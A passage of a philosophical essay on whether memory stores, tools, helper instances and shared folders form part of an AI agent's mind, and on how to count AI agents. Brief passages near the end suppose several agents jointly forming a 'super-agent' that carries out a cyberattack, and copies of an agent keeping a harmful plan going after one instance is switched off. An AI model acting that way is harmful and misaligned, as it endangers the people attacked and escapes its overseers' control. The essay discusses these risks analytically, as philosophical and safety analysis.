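3. Long-term users will come to think in ways that reflect the AI, with mutual information as high as between human colleagues on the same task.
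4. Changes in the model and changes in the user's behaviour will go together.
5. The AI will detect stress, tiredness and mood about as well as a human observer. Zhao calls this the most speculative of the five.

Zhao reports no new experiment, and grants that neither of the two main studies cited for mutual adaptation measured all of its conditions. Both results might instead reflect users who anchor on the AI's suggestions or lose skills of their own. To distinguish these explanations, Zhao would test the person and the AI together on new problems. If the pair does at least as well as the person once did alone, the ability now belongs to the pair and has not been lost. This is a sensible way to detect lost skill, but it does not show whether the AI is part of the person's mind, because a person with a good tool would also do as well as before.

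The same difficulty affects the five predictions. A secretary who has worked for one executive for twenty years may be able to predict her decisions, write letters that pass for hers and notice when she is tired, and each may have changed the other's habits. He would do well on all five predictions and all three criteria, but most people would still say that he and the executive have separate minds.

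Zhao considers the related objection that an accurate model of the weather is not weather. Zhao replies that a weather model is separate from the atmosphere, whereas the AI is in a causal loop with its user. But a weather model that steered cloud-seeding aircraft would be in a causal loop with the atmosphere and still would not be weather.

Zhao's argument depends mainly on the premise that, for the functions in question, behaviour reveals everything essential, so a system that reproduces the behaviour has the function. Functionalists may accept this, but it would follow only that the AI plans, not that its planning belongs to the user, just as two people can each plan without sharing a mind. The premise is also difficult to refute. Zhao says that it would fail if a system matched all of a person's outputs but lacked the ability behind them, and suggests looking for failures on related tasks.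 But a system that failed on those tasks would not have matched all the person's outputs.

Zhao asks critics to name a measurable property that a system meeting all three criteria would still lack. Under Rupert's principle, the burden of proof is instead on those who claim that an AI is part of a person's mind. If a person who merely depends heavily on an AI would produce the same measurements, we have no reason yet to count the AI as part of her mind.

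## Whether a model's memory store and tools are part of the model's own agent

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) apply the idea behind Otto's notebook to Digital Andy, a language model that answers questions about Andy Clark's philosophy. They ask whether its collection of Clark's writings is to the model what the notebook is to Otto. Their question is whether the stored writings are part of the software that produces the answers, rather than part of the person who reads them.

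### A chatbot built from Clark's books

An earlier project on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, called DigiDan, trained a GPT-3 model further on his writings and so changed its weights. Smart and colleagues left the weights alone and gave their model a store to draw on. They built it in four steps:

1. They collected 58 publications with Clark as first author: 7 books, 34 journal articles and 17 contributions to edited volumes. Without notes, figures and reference lists, these came to about 980,000 words.
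2. They cut the text into chunks in two ways. Cutting by paragraph gave 7,931 chunks with an average of 156 tokens, and cutting by section gave 1,086 chunks with an average of 1,146.
3. An embedding model turned each chunk into a list of 1,536 numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
4. They put the chunks and their numbers into an online database.

When a user types a question, a program called the Digital Andy App turns it into numbers too and finds the chunks whose numbers are closest. It puts the closest 20 paragraphs or 5 sections into a prompt, along with the question and an instruction to use the retrieved information, and sends the prompt to the model. The tests used a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, though Smart and colleagues say the system works just as well with later models. Twenty paragraphs of average length make up about 0.25 per cent of the store,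 so the answer depends heavily on which paragraphs the search finds.

The model answered 20 questions with and without retrieval. With a standard prompt and no retrieval, it replied that it was not familiar with Clark's term "wideware", and when asked who Otto was, it explained the Germanic origins of the name. It answered both questions correctly with retrieval, but it also did so without retrieval when the prompt told it to impersonate Clark, so some of his work must have been in its training data.

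The evaluation was informal, since Smart and colleagues ran the set of questions once, took the model's first reply to each and judged the answers themselves. Even so, one extra question shows that the store could supply something the weights did not. The model gave a good answer about Clark's cat, Lolo, only when it retrieved paragraphs, because the search found one that mentioned the cat. The version that retrieved sections had the same books in its store, but its search missed every mention of Lolo because a passing remark barely affects the numbers that represent a long chunk of text.

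The model can be compared to Otto because its weights apparently lacked information about the cat, the database contained it, and the retrieved text shaped the answer. DigiDan, which has Dennett's work trained into its weights, corresponds to Inga. Smart and colleagues find two problems with this parallel.

### Looking up what is already in the weights

Otto needs his notebook because the address is recorded only there. But Digital Andy's model could provide a good deal of information about Clark's philosophy even with retrieval switched off. Smart and colleagues call this overlap the redundancy problem.

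Smart and colleagues answer with a case in which Inga also has a notebook. She looks up the museum's address in it, as Otto does, although she could have remembered it. If the entry guides her walk as Otto's guides his, it is hard to see why her spare memory should matter. Similarly, someone who multiplies 777 by 999 on paper may be able to do it in her head, and a philosopher who counts the work on paper as extended thinking would not change his mind on learning this. Smart and colleagues also put the question to Digital Andy, and its answer agreed with theirs, but they admit that it drew on the same literature as they did.

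I think the answer is correct but incomplete, because redundancy still removes evidence. Inga would walk to 53rd Street with or without the notebook, so her walk doesn't show whether she relied on her memory or the notebook.

 To find out, one would have to make the two sources disagree, as later experiments on models do.

The answer also holds only if the model uses what it retrieves. If someone opened a notebook and then ignored it, we wouldn't say that the notebook held their beliefs. Smart and colleagues report some signs that Digital Andy's model used the retrieved text. A few replies referred to "retrieved information" even though the prompt told the model not to mention it. When asked about the Dark Room Problem, a puzzle for the theory that brains work by predicting their input, the model mentioned that theory only when it had retrieved passages.

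*The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) reports larger tests of whether a model uses a store that it could do without. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had to find entries in an indexed store divided into pages. In one version, each item's value was its own number, so item 247 had the value 247. The model could have answered without looking, yet in all 240 trials it read exactly one page and gave the right value, like Inga checking her notebook for something she could recall without it.

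In another version the entries were encyclopedia facts about English words. With 200 entries and a two-level index, accuracy fell to 27%. In most trials the model used up its budget of 100,000 tokens, and in most it never opened a page of entries. Mainen concludes that the model generated answers from its weights because the subject was familiar. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because with a one-level index and the same number of encyclopedia entries the model read one page and was always right. Mainen tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, only on random strings, so current models may do better on encyclopedia facts. But if a model's use of its store depends on the topic in this way, the same store could meet the constancy condition for unfamiliar topics and fail it for familiar ones.

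### Who starts the search

Digital Andy raises what Smart and colleagues call the agency problem. In the familiar examples of extended minds, the individual whose mind supposedly extends also starts the process, as when Otto opens his notebook because he wants to get to the museum. In Digital Andy, a separate program, the App, runs the search before the model has received anything.

The App also receives the question, calls the model and displays the answer, so the process starts and ends with the App. Smart and colleagues find nothing in the flow of information to rule out describing the model as part of the App's extended processing, rather than the App as part of the model's. They conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system. According to a footnote, the three do not all agree on how much the agency problem matters, and the paper gives the view of Smart, the lead author, so Clark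 may not share this conclusion.

They also consider a case in which a man called George does Otto's lookups. If George acts at Otto's request, or watches him closely enough to anticipate what he will need, perhaps Otto's mind still extends. The App does neither. It searches with the user's question, and would run the same search no matter which model it was about to call.

Still, a subject may not have to start a search for the result to count as its memory. Much of what people remember comes back unasked. When Inga smells floor polish and thinks of her old school, she is still the one remembering. One could reply that something in Inga's brain set off the recall, whereas nothing in the model set off the search. But this difference matters only if the App is outside the agent, which is the point in dispute. If the App is part of Digital Andy, then Digital Andy does start its own searches.

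Smart and colleagues use "Digital Andy" to mean the model together with the retrieved information when they describe the system, but the model alone when they discuss agency. Their negative verdict is reasonable for the model alone, though it leaves open whether the store is part of the larger system.

### When the model makes the request

Smart and colleagues think that another method, active retrieval, avoids the problems of both redundancy and agency. The model starts a reply, and a search follows if the probabilities it assigned to its own words suggest that the reply will be poor. Otherwise it answers from its weights. Redundancy is less of a problem because the search happens only where the weights fall short, and agency is less of a problem because the model's state determines whether there is a search. Code around the model still has to compare the probabilities with a threshold,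 so the model does not start the search entirely by itself.

In many current agents, the model's output includes the request, as when the shop's agent asked for the refund policies. Smart and colleagues also mention ChatGPT's web search, which the model can start without the user explicitly asking for it. A model that does this is no longer a passive recipient. The scaffold still carries out the request, but its next step depends on what the model has just produced.

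But leaving the decision to the model can make the coupling looser. *Memory in the Loop* gave four of OpenAI's GPT-5 models tools for saving and recalling facts while they planned a trip. A traveller stated five requirements early on, which soon dropped out of view because the models could see only the last four messages. The agents saved 7 to 17 items per run, often including the same requirement in several wordings, because they could not see what they had already saved. They read the store only once per run, when the traveller asked for the full list at the end. That read returned at most eight items, and when duplicates filled those places, a stored requirement was left out of the answer. Even that read followed an instruction in the prompt to call the recall tool when the user asked for earlier information. The paper does not claim that this store was part of the agent's working memory.

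It does make that claim for a store that the model never queries. In this second test, an agent sorts 24 security alerts, half of which repeat earlier alerts in different words. Whenever the model's output calls for an investigation, code checks the store for a match and blocks the investigation if it finds one. The design ensures constancy because the check is built into the loop, and automatic endorsement because the system acts on the result without further scrutiny.

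By the standard of the agency problem, the trip planner is a better case than the alert sorter. The two papers reach opposite results because they differ on what counts as the subject that remembers. If the subject is the model alone, a search that the model requests is the better candidate for its own remembering. If the subject also includes the code that runs the model, a search that the code always makes is better, and it hardly matters which component starts it. Anthropic's memory tool falls in between, because the model requests the files, but in response to an inserted instruction.

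The same difference affects what goes into the store. To stop the duplicates, *Memory in the Loop* added a check that skips a save if the store already holds a close match. The tool returns "saved" either way. With the check, average recall rose from 3.6–4.8 requirements out of five, depending on the model, to 4.8–5. We would call it tampering if a clerk threw away some of Otto's notes and told him they were in the notebook, but we call it forgetting when Inga's brain merges and discards memories without her knowledge, as it does all the time. Whether the check is more like the clerk or the brain depends on whether its code is part of the agent.

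### Computation instead of cognition

Many readers will doubt that a language model believes or remembers anything. Smart and colleagues suggest that these readers treat the model as a purely computational system and the search as an extended computation, one that runs partly on resources outside the system. Smart and colleagues point out that philosophers have made similar claims about non-mental processes, such as how bluefin tuna swim and how certain insects digest food. In 2023, Clark wrote of "extended computing" in neural networks that use a separate memory, for example to find a route through the London Underground with a stored map.

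This move avoids the objection that a part of a mind needs meaning of its own, since nobody requires that of a part of a computation. But it gives up most of what made the original thesis controversial. Few people would dispute that a payroll program carries out an extended computation in this sense when it queries a database on another machine. The original thesis also claimed that Otto himself extends into his notebook, and that claim has no counterpart for the payroll program. The agency problem also remains, since we can still ask whether the search belongs to the model's computation or to the App's.

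*Memory in the Loop* similarly claims only that a fast store can fill the same place in an agent's design as the context window, which engineers already call working memory. A reader who rejects the extended mind can still accept all the paper's measurements.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the models we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. These terms let us ask whether a note in a memory file is one of an agent's quasi-beliefs without first deciding whether the agent has a mind. The coupling conditions also make sense on this reading, because they concern how a subject uses information.

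### One agent's parts against the four conditions

Suppose the shop that sold the kettle gives its agent web search and a code interpreter, which runs short programs the model writes. The agent handles 1,000 messages in a month. We can then treat constancy as the number of messages for which the agent used a resource divided by the number for which the resource was relevant. All the counts in this table are invented, and the other columns are judgements about how such an agent would usually work.

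| Part | Constancy (invented counts) | Accessibility | Automatic endorsement | Past endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Context window | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Memory file the agent wrote | 380 of 400 (95%) | Yes, after a request | Yes | Yes, if the same agent wrote it |
| Operator's instructions | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) | Yes | Yes | No |
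| Web search | 90 of 200 (45%) | Varies | No | No |
| Code interpreter | 120 of 150 (80%) | Yes, after a request | Mostly | Hardly applies |

The weights do not meet the condition of past endorsement, because training put the information there and the agent never accepted it. Since the weights belong to the agent if anything does, past endorsement cannot be a requirement, as Clark and Chalmers suspected. Nor does the agent have to trust its weights for them to be part of it. Suppose the shop tells its agent never to rely on its general knowledge of consumer law and always to check the policy file. The agent would then stop accepting some of the information in its weights, but that information would still be part of the agent. Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, similarly says that a person's unreliable memory is still part of their mind. The conditions may help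 us decide doubtful cases, but they do not define what it is to be part of an agent.

The case for counting the context window as part of the agent is mixed because its contents come from different sources. It holds the model's own earlier output, but it may also hold a customer's claim that a kettle arrived broken, which the agent may have good reason to check.

The memory file is the closest to Otto's notebook, but its high rate depends on how we count. In the trip-planning test, the agents read their store on the one occasion when the traveller asked for earlier information, a rate of 100%. The rate falls to 17% if we count all six turns, and to 4% in a version with 25 turns. The right figure depends on how often the requirements were relevant. An agent that suggests a restaurant without checking whether the traveller is vegetarian has missed a relevant occasion, even if nobody asked it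 to recall anything.

The operator's instructions meet the three conditions that Clark later kept as well as the memory file does, even though someone else wrote the instructions and the scaffold loads them without the agent asking. Only an instruction that states a fact, such as when the warehouse closes, could work like a belief. A command to be polite is closer to a goal, or to an order from an employer, however constantly the agent follows it.

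Web search fails the trust condition, as Clark judged that Google on a phone does. An agent that accepted the first result it found would come closer to meeting the condition, but it would probably give worse answers.

The code interpreter is more like the rotate button in Tetris than a memory store, because the four conditions were about belief and the interpreter does not hold facts that the agent once accepted. To add up the refunds on 214 orders, the agent writes a short program, gets an error because one price is missing, corrects the program and runs it again. Each result affects the next step, as in long multiplication on paper. If we count the work on paper as part of a person's calculating, we should count running the program as part of the agent's.

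That does not make the whole Python programming language part of the agent. Trott suggests counting only the components relevant to a particular piece of behaviour, so a search would bring in the pages the agent opened but not the entire internet. This keeps the system to a reasonable size. But relevance to the behaviour is a causal standard, and the museum's receptionist would also meet it if Otto phoned her for the address.

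### The weights, the conversation or the whole system

Whether the agent has already endorsed what is in the memory file depends on whether the agent now reading it is the same one that wrote it, and that depends on what we take the agent to be.

If it is the weights, then the customer's message and even the model's half-written reply are outside it. Every prompt would extend the agent, and the notion of extension would no longer distinguish anything. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists four candidates that Chalmers considers for what we talk to:

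- the model itself
- the hardware running it
- a virtual instance, which may be spread over many machines
- a thread, the sequence of hardware interactions that makes up one conversation

Chalmers rejects the model as the agent and prefers the thread, which he describes as a virtual entity bound to the memory of a conversation. Congdon thinks the search for the agent's physical location fails.

A thread resembles Otto in some ways. The contents of its context belong to it, it has no memory of anything earlier, and it can look up what it lacks in a file. But Otto wrote his own notes and has relied on them for years. A thread that opens a file left by another thread is more like a nurse reading the notes from the previous shift. It may also end a minute later, so it has little time to come to rely on the file. Several threads can use one file at once, and whether that makes them one agent is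 a separate question.

The remaining option is that the agent is the whole system of model, scaffold and store. Van Duijn and colleagues note that such a system can have an ability the bare model lacks. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, explicit reasoning and verification steps turned failed coordination into reasonable play. Trott quotes the linguist Tal Linzen as saying that a model combined with a Python interpreter is no longer a language model. Both remarks concern what to credit with an ability. A system can deserve that credit without being a single agent, just as the payroll program and its database form a system but not an agent.

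A better reason for including the store is that it helps explain what the agent does over time. Suppose the shop's agent refuses a customer a third refund for the same kettle in March because it noted the first two in January. No instance lasted from January to March. The weights and the scaffold did, but nothing that happened in January changed them, so only the store kept a record of the earlier refunds.

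This bears on Rupert's point that psychology needs an individual who persists. Otto would still be there without his notebook, but without the shop agent's store, only a model and some code that no experience has altered would persist. One can still give an embedded account, in which an instance in March consulted a record from January. But anyone who wants a single agent with a history has good reason to include the store. The store is then part of the agent from the start, more like Inga's biological memory than Otto's notebook, so it doesn't extend an agent that already existed without it.

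### What counts as outside

Otto's notebook is outside him in the sense that it is outside his skin, but software has no skin to mark such a boundary. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum post, repeats Chalmers's argument that the shopping cart on Amazon's website is one real cart, though it is virtual and runs on many machines around the world. If an agent is virtual in the same way, we cannot tell what lies outside it from where the hardware is.

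Designers sometimes draw the line by type of action. Trott describes a framework, Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents, that treats searching a memory database as an internal action and navigating a website as an external one. It classes both the model's weights and the code that engineers write for carrying out actions as procedural memory, the kind involved in knowing how to ride a bicycle. This is useful for organising a design, but suppose the shop's agent looks up delivery times on a courier's website and saves the page in its memory folder. The next lookup is internal, although the text is the same and the agent has no more reason to trust it. The paper that introduced the framework leaves the boundary between agent and environment as an open question.

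*Memory in the Loop* uses speed instead. It calculates how many lookups an agent can afford in each step of its reasoning:

f = β / (1 − β) × r / c

Here r is the time one reasoning step takes, c is the time one lookup takes, and β is the largest share of the total time the designer allows for memory. A store on a distant server takes about 312 milliseconds per lookup, including the time to convert the query into numbers over the network. With β at 0.1 and steps of one second, this limits the agent to 0.36 lookups per step. A store in the same program, with a small local model to convert the query, takes about 0.117 milliseconds per lookup and allows 953 per step. The paper regards the slow store as a tool that the agent consults, and the fast one as eligible to be part of its working memory.

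The alert-sorting test shows that lookup speed can affect the outcome. The agent repeated none of the 12 duplicate investigations with the fast store, but repeated 7.2 on average when each lookup had an added delay of 110 milliseconds. The delayed store would have given the same answers, but the experimenters had allowed 100 milliseconds per turn for memory, and the code skipped any check that did not fit. The embedded view predicts this result just as well, because an agent that depends on a store will do worse when it has no time to use it.

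Using speed to set the agent's boundary has some odd consequences. If a slower model takes ten seconds per step, the distant store allows about 3.6 lookups per step and becomes eligible as working memory, although the store has not changed. The paper accepts that what counts as working memory depends on the speed of the thinker. By the paper's own standard, Otto's notebook is too slow for working memory but counts as extended long-term memory, so a store can fail the speed test and still be part of the mind. The fast store was in the same program as the scaffold, on an Apple computer, while OpenAI's models ran elsewhere, so the store was inside the agent only if the scaffold was.

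Mainen applies the parity principle without using location or speed. An indexed set of files lets a model find what it needs, as a larger context window would, so Mainen counts the model and its files as a different cognitive system rather than a model with a tool. To find one of 500 entries spread over 50 pages, GPT-4o-mini typically read 21 pages without an index and one page with it. But a library catalogue also helps people find books faster, and that doesn't make the catalogue part of them. Zhou and colleagues similarly say that a shopping list does not expand anyone's biological memory.

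What is inside a person's skull is roughly what goes wherever she goes, changes with her experience, and is hard for other people to edit. In an AI agent, these features belong to different parts. The weights are always in use but do not change with the agent's work. The context window changes constantly, but customers and operators write much of it. The memory file records what the agent has done, but the agent has to fetch it and the operator may be able to rewrite it. "Outside the weights" still has a clear meaning, and it describes the difference between Digital Andy and DigiDan, but we have to decide what the agent is before we can say what is outside it. We can't use the parity principle to decide that, because we apply it by comparing an outside process with one we already accept as the subject's own.

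## Whether several AI instances can be one agent

A waiter may know at once which dish a regular customer liked best, even when the customer can't remember. Clark and Chalmers suggest that the waiter may then hold some of the customer's beliefs about his favourite meals, and perhaps some of his desires. They say much the same of a secretary, an accountant or a collaborator, and of an unusually interdependent couple, in which one partner does for the other what the notebook does for Otto. In their view, the main requirement is a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility, which two people may have in one domain but not in others.

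The claim that one person can hold another's beliefs is weaker than the claim that the two become one person. It also has an odd consequence, because people, unlike notebooks, learn things on their own. Suppose an executive relies on her secretary to remember all her appointments, and he has just heard that Tuesday's meeting has moved to Wednesday. If his memory holds her beliefs, she already believes the meeting is on Wednesday, although nobody has told her. Clark and Chalmers ask a similar question about a notebook that someone has tampered with, and leave it open.

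Instances of a language model may seem more likely than several people to form one agent, since they can have identical weights. They can also exchange text, and Clark and Chalmers think that people are coupled to one another mainly through language. But some instances with identical weights don't exchange text, and instances of different models can exchange it too.

### Two copies with no channel

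If a shop and a bank use the same model in unconnected systems, the two instances have the same general knowledge and will often give the same answer. But when a customer tells the shop's instance that her kettle is broken, nothing changes in the bank's instance. Neither instance can access the other's context, so neither can consult or rely on it, and the arrangement meets none of the coupling conditions.

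The instances agree because they use the same trained weights. Two printed copies of a railway timetable agree for a similar reason, and if someone corrects one by hand, the other still shows the old time. A developer who changed the weights would affect both instances, but neither instance would have affected the other.

Chalmers compares the situation to the television series *Severance*, in which some people have one personality at work and another at home, in the same body. Congdon reports that Chalmers leans towards the view that psychological links such as memory make someone the same person over time. On that view, the worker and the person at home are two people, and the instances at the shop and the bank are two agents.

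Identical weights matter once there is a channel between instances. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that a model stores intermediate results for every token it processes and draws on them at each later step. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, a prediction that follows 100 tokens draws on 64,000 links to them (8 in each of 80 layers for each token), and each link carries 128 numbers. When a conversation moves to another server, the new server usually receives only the transcript, but if it runs the same model, it can rebuild the stored results almost exactly.

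A different model reading the same text would build different internal states. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", an internal feature for the word "rabbit" was active before Claude began the new line. Another model that took over after the words "His hunger" might end the line with "habit" instead. Having identical weights therefore affects how much one instance can pass to another through text, but the second instance still has to receive the text.

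### A lead instance and its helpers

Suppose the shop asks its agent why so many kettles arrive broken. The lead instance starts three helpers, each with a clean context window. One reads the customers' messages, another the courier's records and the third the packaging specifications. The helper reading the courier's records reports that 41 of the 52 broken kettles passed through the same depot. The lead instance might immediately recommend changing courier based on this figure, or it might first check ten of the records against the report.

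If the lead instance simply uses a figure that a helper reports, it meets the condition of automatic endorsement. A single check of a surprising figure is only weak evidence against this, since people also double-check memories that seem wrong. But if the lead's instructions require it to spot-check every report, it is treating its helpers as outside sources.

Even without any checks, the helper is a poor match for Otto's notebook, because it exists for only a few minutes and ends when it has reported. Until the report arrives, the figure is only in the helper's context window, and there is little reason to say that the lead instance already believes it. The helper is more like the guidebook that a tourist opens once. A permanent helper that the lead always asked about deliveries would be closer to the secretary.

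The case for an extended process is better. If the lead instance had counted the kettles in its own context window, the count would have been part of its reasoning, so by the parity principle the helper's count should be part of it too. But one request followed by one report is not close interaction by Haugeland's standard, since it resembles the department's report to the dean. A helper that uses 40,000 tokens and returns 1,500, figures within the ranges Anthropic's engineers give, passes on less than 4% of its text. The interaction would be closer if the lead narrowed its question after each partial result, asking first about the depot, then one shift, then one loading bay.

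In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of corporation that humans would own and AIs would run. They expect its AI managers to audit their helpers and test new ones. These checks would help keep the corporation pursuing one set of goals, and so make it a single agent for legal purposes. But under the trust condition, the same checks would keep each helper outside the manager's mind, so a well-run team could be one agent in their sense without being an extended mind.

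### Many instances and one store

Suppose five instances answer the shop's customers, and all read and write to one memory folder. One records in the folder that the lids on a new kettle crack in transit, so customers who want a replacement do not need to send a photograph. The others read the note before their next replies and stop asking for photographs. If someone edits the note, all five will change what they do.

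An instance that always reads the folder and acts on what it finds meets the conditions of constancy, accessibility and automatic endorsement. Past endorsement is harder to meet, because only one of the five instances, the one that wrote the note, had accepted the information before reading it.

So far this couples each instance to the folder. If the five instances could only read the folder, they would all depend on it without affecting each other, like passengers who use the same timetable. Because they can also write in it, what one instance learns changes what the others do. This channel between them is also a risk, because if one instance saves a customer's false claim as a fact, the others will act on it. A careful designer might make each instance check where a note came from, but then the folder would no longer meet the trust condition.

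### Direction, overlap and chaining

In the restaurant example, the customer relies on the waiter's memory but the waiter doesn't rely on the customer's, so it is clear whose mind would be extended. The lead instance and its helper rely on each other, because the lead needs the helper's figure and the helper needs the lead to tell it what to look for. The agency problem that Smart and colleagues raised for Digital Andy gives a reason to treat the lead as the subject, since the lead starts the exchange. However, a user's request and the scaffold started the lead.

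The lead and the helper may each extend into the other, but they would still be two overlapping agents, because extension can be confined to one domain, like the waiter's knowledge of meals. The helper would hold some of the lead's information about depots, and the lead would hold some of the helper's information about the task.

Gertler's example of the twins Otto and Ingo, who share a notebook, raises the question of whether two people can have literally the same belief. When the shop's five instances share one store, deleting one line could remove a belief from all five at once. Sharing a store can't be enough to make them a single agent with one memory, even if one might prefer that description to five agents with the same belief. Suppose instances A and B share a folder of refund policies, while B and C share a folder of delivery times. If sharing a folder made two instances one agent,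 A would be the same agent as B, and B the same agent as C. A and C would then also be the same agent, although they have no folder in common.

Chains of reliance raise a related problem. The helper gets its figure from the courier's database. If the database is part of the helper and the helper is part of the lead, then the database should be part of the lead, since a part of a part is normally a part of the whole. Yet the coupling conditions can hold for each link and fail for the chain. Suppose the helper accepts 90% of what it finds in the database without checking, and the lead accepts 90% of what the helper passes on. If these rates are independent, the share that gets through both steps unchecked is

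0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or 81%.

A chain of four such links would be about 66% reliable. If we required 85% for automatic endorsement, the chain would fail even though each link would pass. The lead may also lack permission to open the database.

Clark and Chalmers could reply that only some of the information the helper holds becomes part of the lead, not the helper itself. Similarly, the customer's mind may include the waiter's memory of a dish without including the waiter. This avoids the contradiction, but if instances can share beliefs without being parts of each other, then showing that a belief extends from one to another does not show that they are one agent.

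### A group with its own opinions

People say that a company wants to sell a factory, or that a committee believes a bridge is unsafe. Some philosophers take such statements literally and treat the group as an agent made up of other agents. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) gives the definition that the philosopher Christian List uses. An agent represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on its surroundings on the basis of both. Peter French argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure, consisting of an organisational chart and decision-making rules, that turns the actions and intentions of individuals into corporate decisions. In an AI system, the scaffold could supply such a structure.

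List and Philip Pettit, who developed the theory of group agency, showed why a group's opinions can't always simply follow those of its members. Suppose three instances vote on whether to give a customer a refund. The shop pays only if the customer bought the kettle within the last thirty days and it arrived broken.

| | Bought within thirty days? | Broken on arrival? | Pay the refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
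| Instance A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instance B | Yes | No | No |
| Instance C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each instance is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions for a refund and a majority rejects the refund. The group could avoid this by voting only on the conditions and letting the results determine the answer. It would then conclude that it should pay the refund, although two of its three members oppose it.

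This relation differs from Otto's to his notebook, which has no opinions that could conflict with his. It also eases the earlier difficulties. No member has to extend into another, and one person can belong to two clubs. Membership also doesn't pass along a chain as parthood does, so a club's members don't become members of a national federation just because their club joins it. But the theory adds little to the case of the broken kettles, where the lead instance alone decides what to recommend. It would fit the shared folder better if the shop had rules for which notes go in and which prevail when they conflict.

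Group agency usually requires much more than coordination. *The Hermon Moment* (2026), which discusses the agents that shared a message board in July 2026, does not claim that the board met all the criteria of corporate agency. Some philosophers reject collective agency. In the debate about whether a whole people can be guilty of a crime, they accept aggregated agency, what the members do taken together, but deny conglomerated agency, which would belong to the collective itself.

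*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that fully automated corporations could become group agents, and that coordinated collectives could consist of copies of one base agent. It leaves open how much better copies of one model can do together than alone. Copies with the same instructions may tend to make the same mistakes, in which case combining their votes would add little. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) argues that knowing when a group counts as one agent matters for safety, because simple systems might accidentally form a "super-agent" with abilities and goals that none of them has alone. For example, several agents might combine individually harmless skills to carry out a cyberattack.

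### Finding a ship's position

The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins describes shared cognition without assuming either an extended individual or a group agent. His example in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) is a navigation team working out a US Navy ship's position near land. Sailors on either side of the ship take the bearings of landmarks and report them by telephone. Another sailor writes the bearings down, and another draws them as lines on a chart, which cross at the ship's position. The calculation is spread across several people, their instruments and the chart, and no one person does all of it.

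We can describe the work on the broken kettles in the same way. Information passes from the courier's database to a helper's count, then to a short report and then to a recommendation. An engineer can look for the step that introduced an error without deciding whose thought the count was. The problem of direction no longer arises, because this description doesn't require anyone to own the process.

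But for the same reason, we can't use the description to determine where an agent ends. The sailors remain separate people while they work out the ship's position together.

### What a user is talking to

To decide whether several instances are one agent, we need a way to count agents. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers chooses the thread as what a user talks to, based on five requirements. The candidate must do the processing, persist through the conversation, have coherent apparent beliefs and desires, really have the ones it appears to have, and be a single system. The model doesn't meet these requirements because it is an abstract function that doesn't change as the conversation goes on. A piece of hardware doesn't either, because one conversation can move between servers and one server can handle many conversations.

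In a thread, each instance receives the conversational history of the one before. A helper with a clean context window does not receive the lead's history, so it starts a new thread. But a system can copy the whole conversation to several instances, which branches the thread. The branches can't all be the same agent as the original, because they would then be the same agent as each other while doing different jobs. Arbel and colleagues begin with such a case, in which an agent improving a home internet connection makes seventeen copies of itself. They ask whether there is now one agent or eighteen.

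The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that anything persists through a conversation in the relevant sense. He imagines a doctor who promises a patient the same doctor at every visit, on the grounds that each new doctor will read the full transcripts. Keeling and Street (2026) reply in *What's it like to be a chat?* that two running copies of one model are more alike than two doctors, and that a second doctor with the same memories and dispositions as the first would be psychologically continuous with the first.

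Keeling and Street also argue that the user and the model create the character in a chat together, like players in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. On their view, the character is not inside any instance, so it can persist when the instance, or even the model, changes.

Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by pointing to the model's stored intermediate results, which they think connect the steps of a conversation far more richly than a transcript could. But the same model can rebuild those results from the transcript alone, which makes this reply less decisive. Their argument is stronger against identifying the mind with the thread. If a different model takes over halfway through a conversation, it replaces the stored results with its own, and they conclude that a new mind is probably present. They therefore prefer the virtual instance, which is one model running in one conversation, regardless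 of hardware.

They also take seriously a proposal that would unite instances that have no way to communicate. On the model-persona view, all the stretches of conversation in which a given model has the same persona, or stable character, belong to one mind. The instances at the shop and the bank could then be one mind if both had the usual assistant persona. The view works only if personas are clearly distinct. Researchers had three open models play 275 roles and measured how the models' internal activity varied. Four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation in one model, while another needed nineteen to reach the same share. This shows that the differences between roles have a fairly simple structure, but not that the roles fall into separate groups. People's heights and weights also vary along few dimensions, yet they don't sort people into separate groups.

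*This Is So Claude!* (2026) doubts that the ordinary notion of an AI includes anything like a region in a space of personas. A more basic worry is that sharing a character doesn't pass information between instances, so the bank's instance still has no information about the kettle.

Arbel and colleagues count agents by their goals because they want the law to be able to deter each agent. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. If both are happy as long as either one gets what she wants, punishing only one achieves nothing, so the law should treat them as one agent.

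The proposals give different numbers of agents for the same arrangements. In every column of the table except the last, all instances run the same model, each in its own conversation.

| What we count | Two unconnected copies | A lead and three helpers | Five instances with one store | One conversation that switches model once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Virtual instances (Beckmann and Butlin) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
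| Threads (Chalmers) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Model-personas | 1 if the persona is the same | 1 if the persona is the same | 1 if the persona is the same | 2 |
| Sets of shared goals (Arbel and colleagues) | 1 if they share goals | 1 if they share goals | 1 if they share goals | 1 if the goals stay the same |

None of these proposals treats a shared store as enough by itself to make several instances one agent. The folder could make the five instances one agent only by giving them a common history, as the shop's records did for the agent that refused a third refund. The case for this is stronger when the folder holds most of what the instances have learned, and weaker when each has a long conversation of its own. Beckmann and Butlin allow that no single way of counting may be clearly correct, and the shop may need more than one. To find out which instances have seen a customer's complaint, it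 should count threads and check what each has read from the folder. To find out whether switching off one instance would stop a harmful plan, it needs to know which other instances have the same goal.

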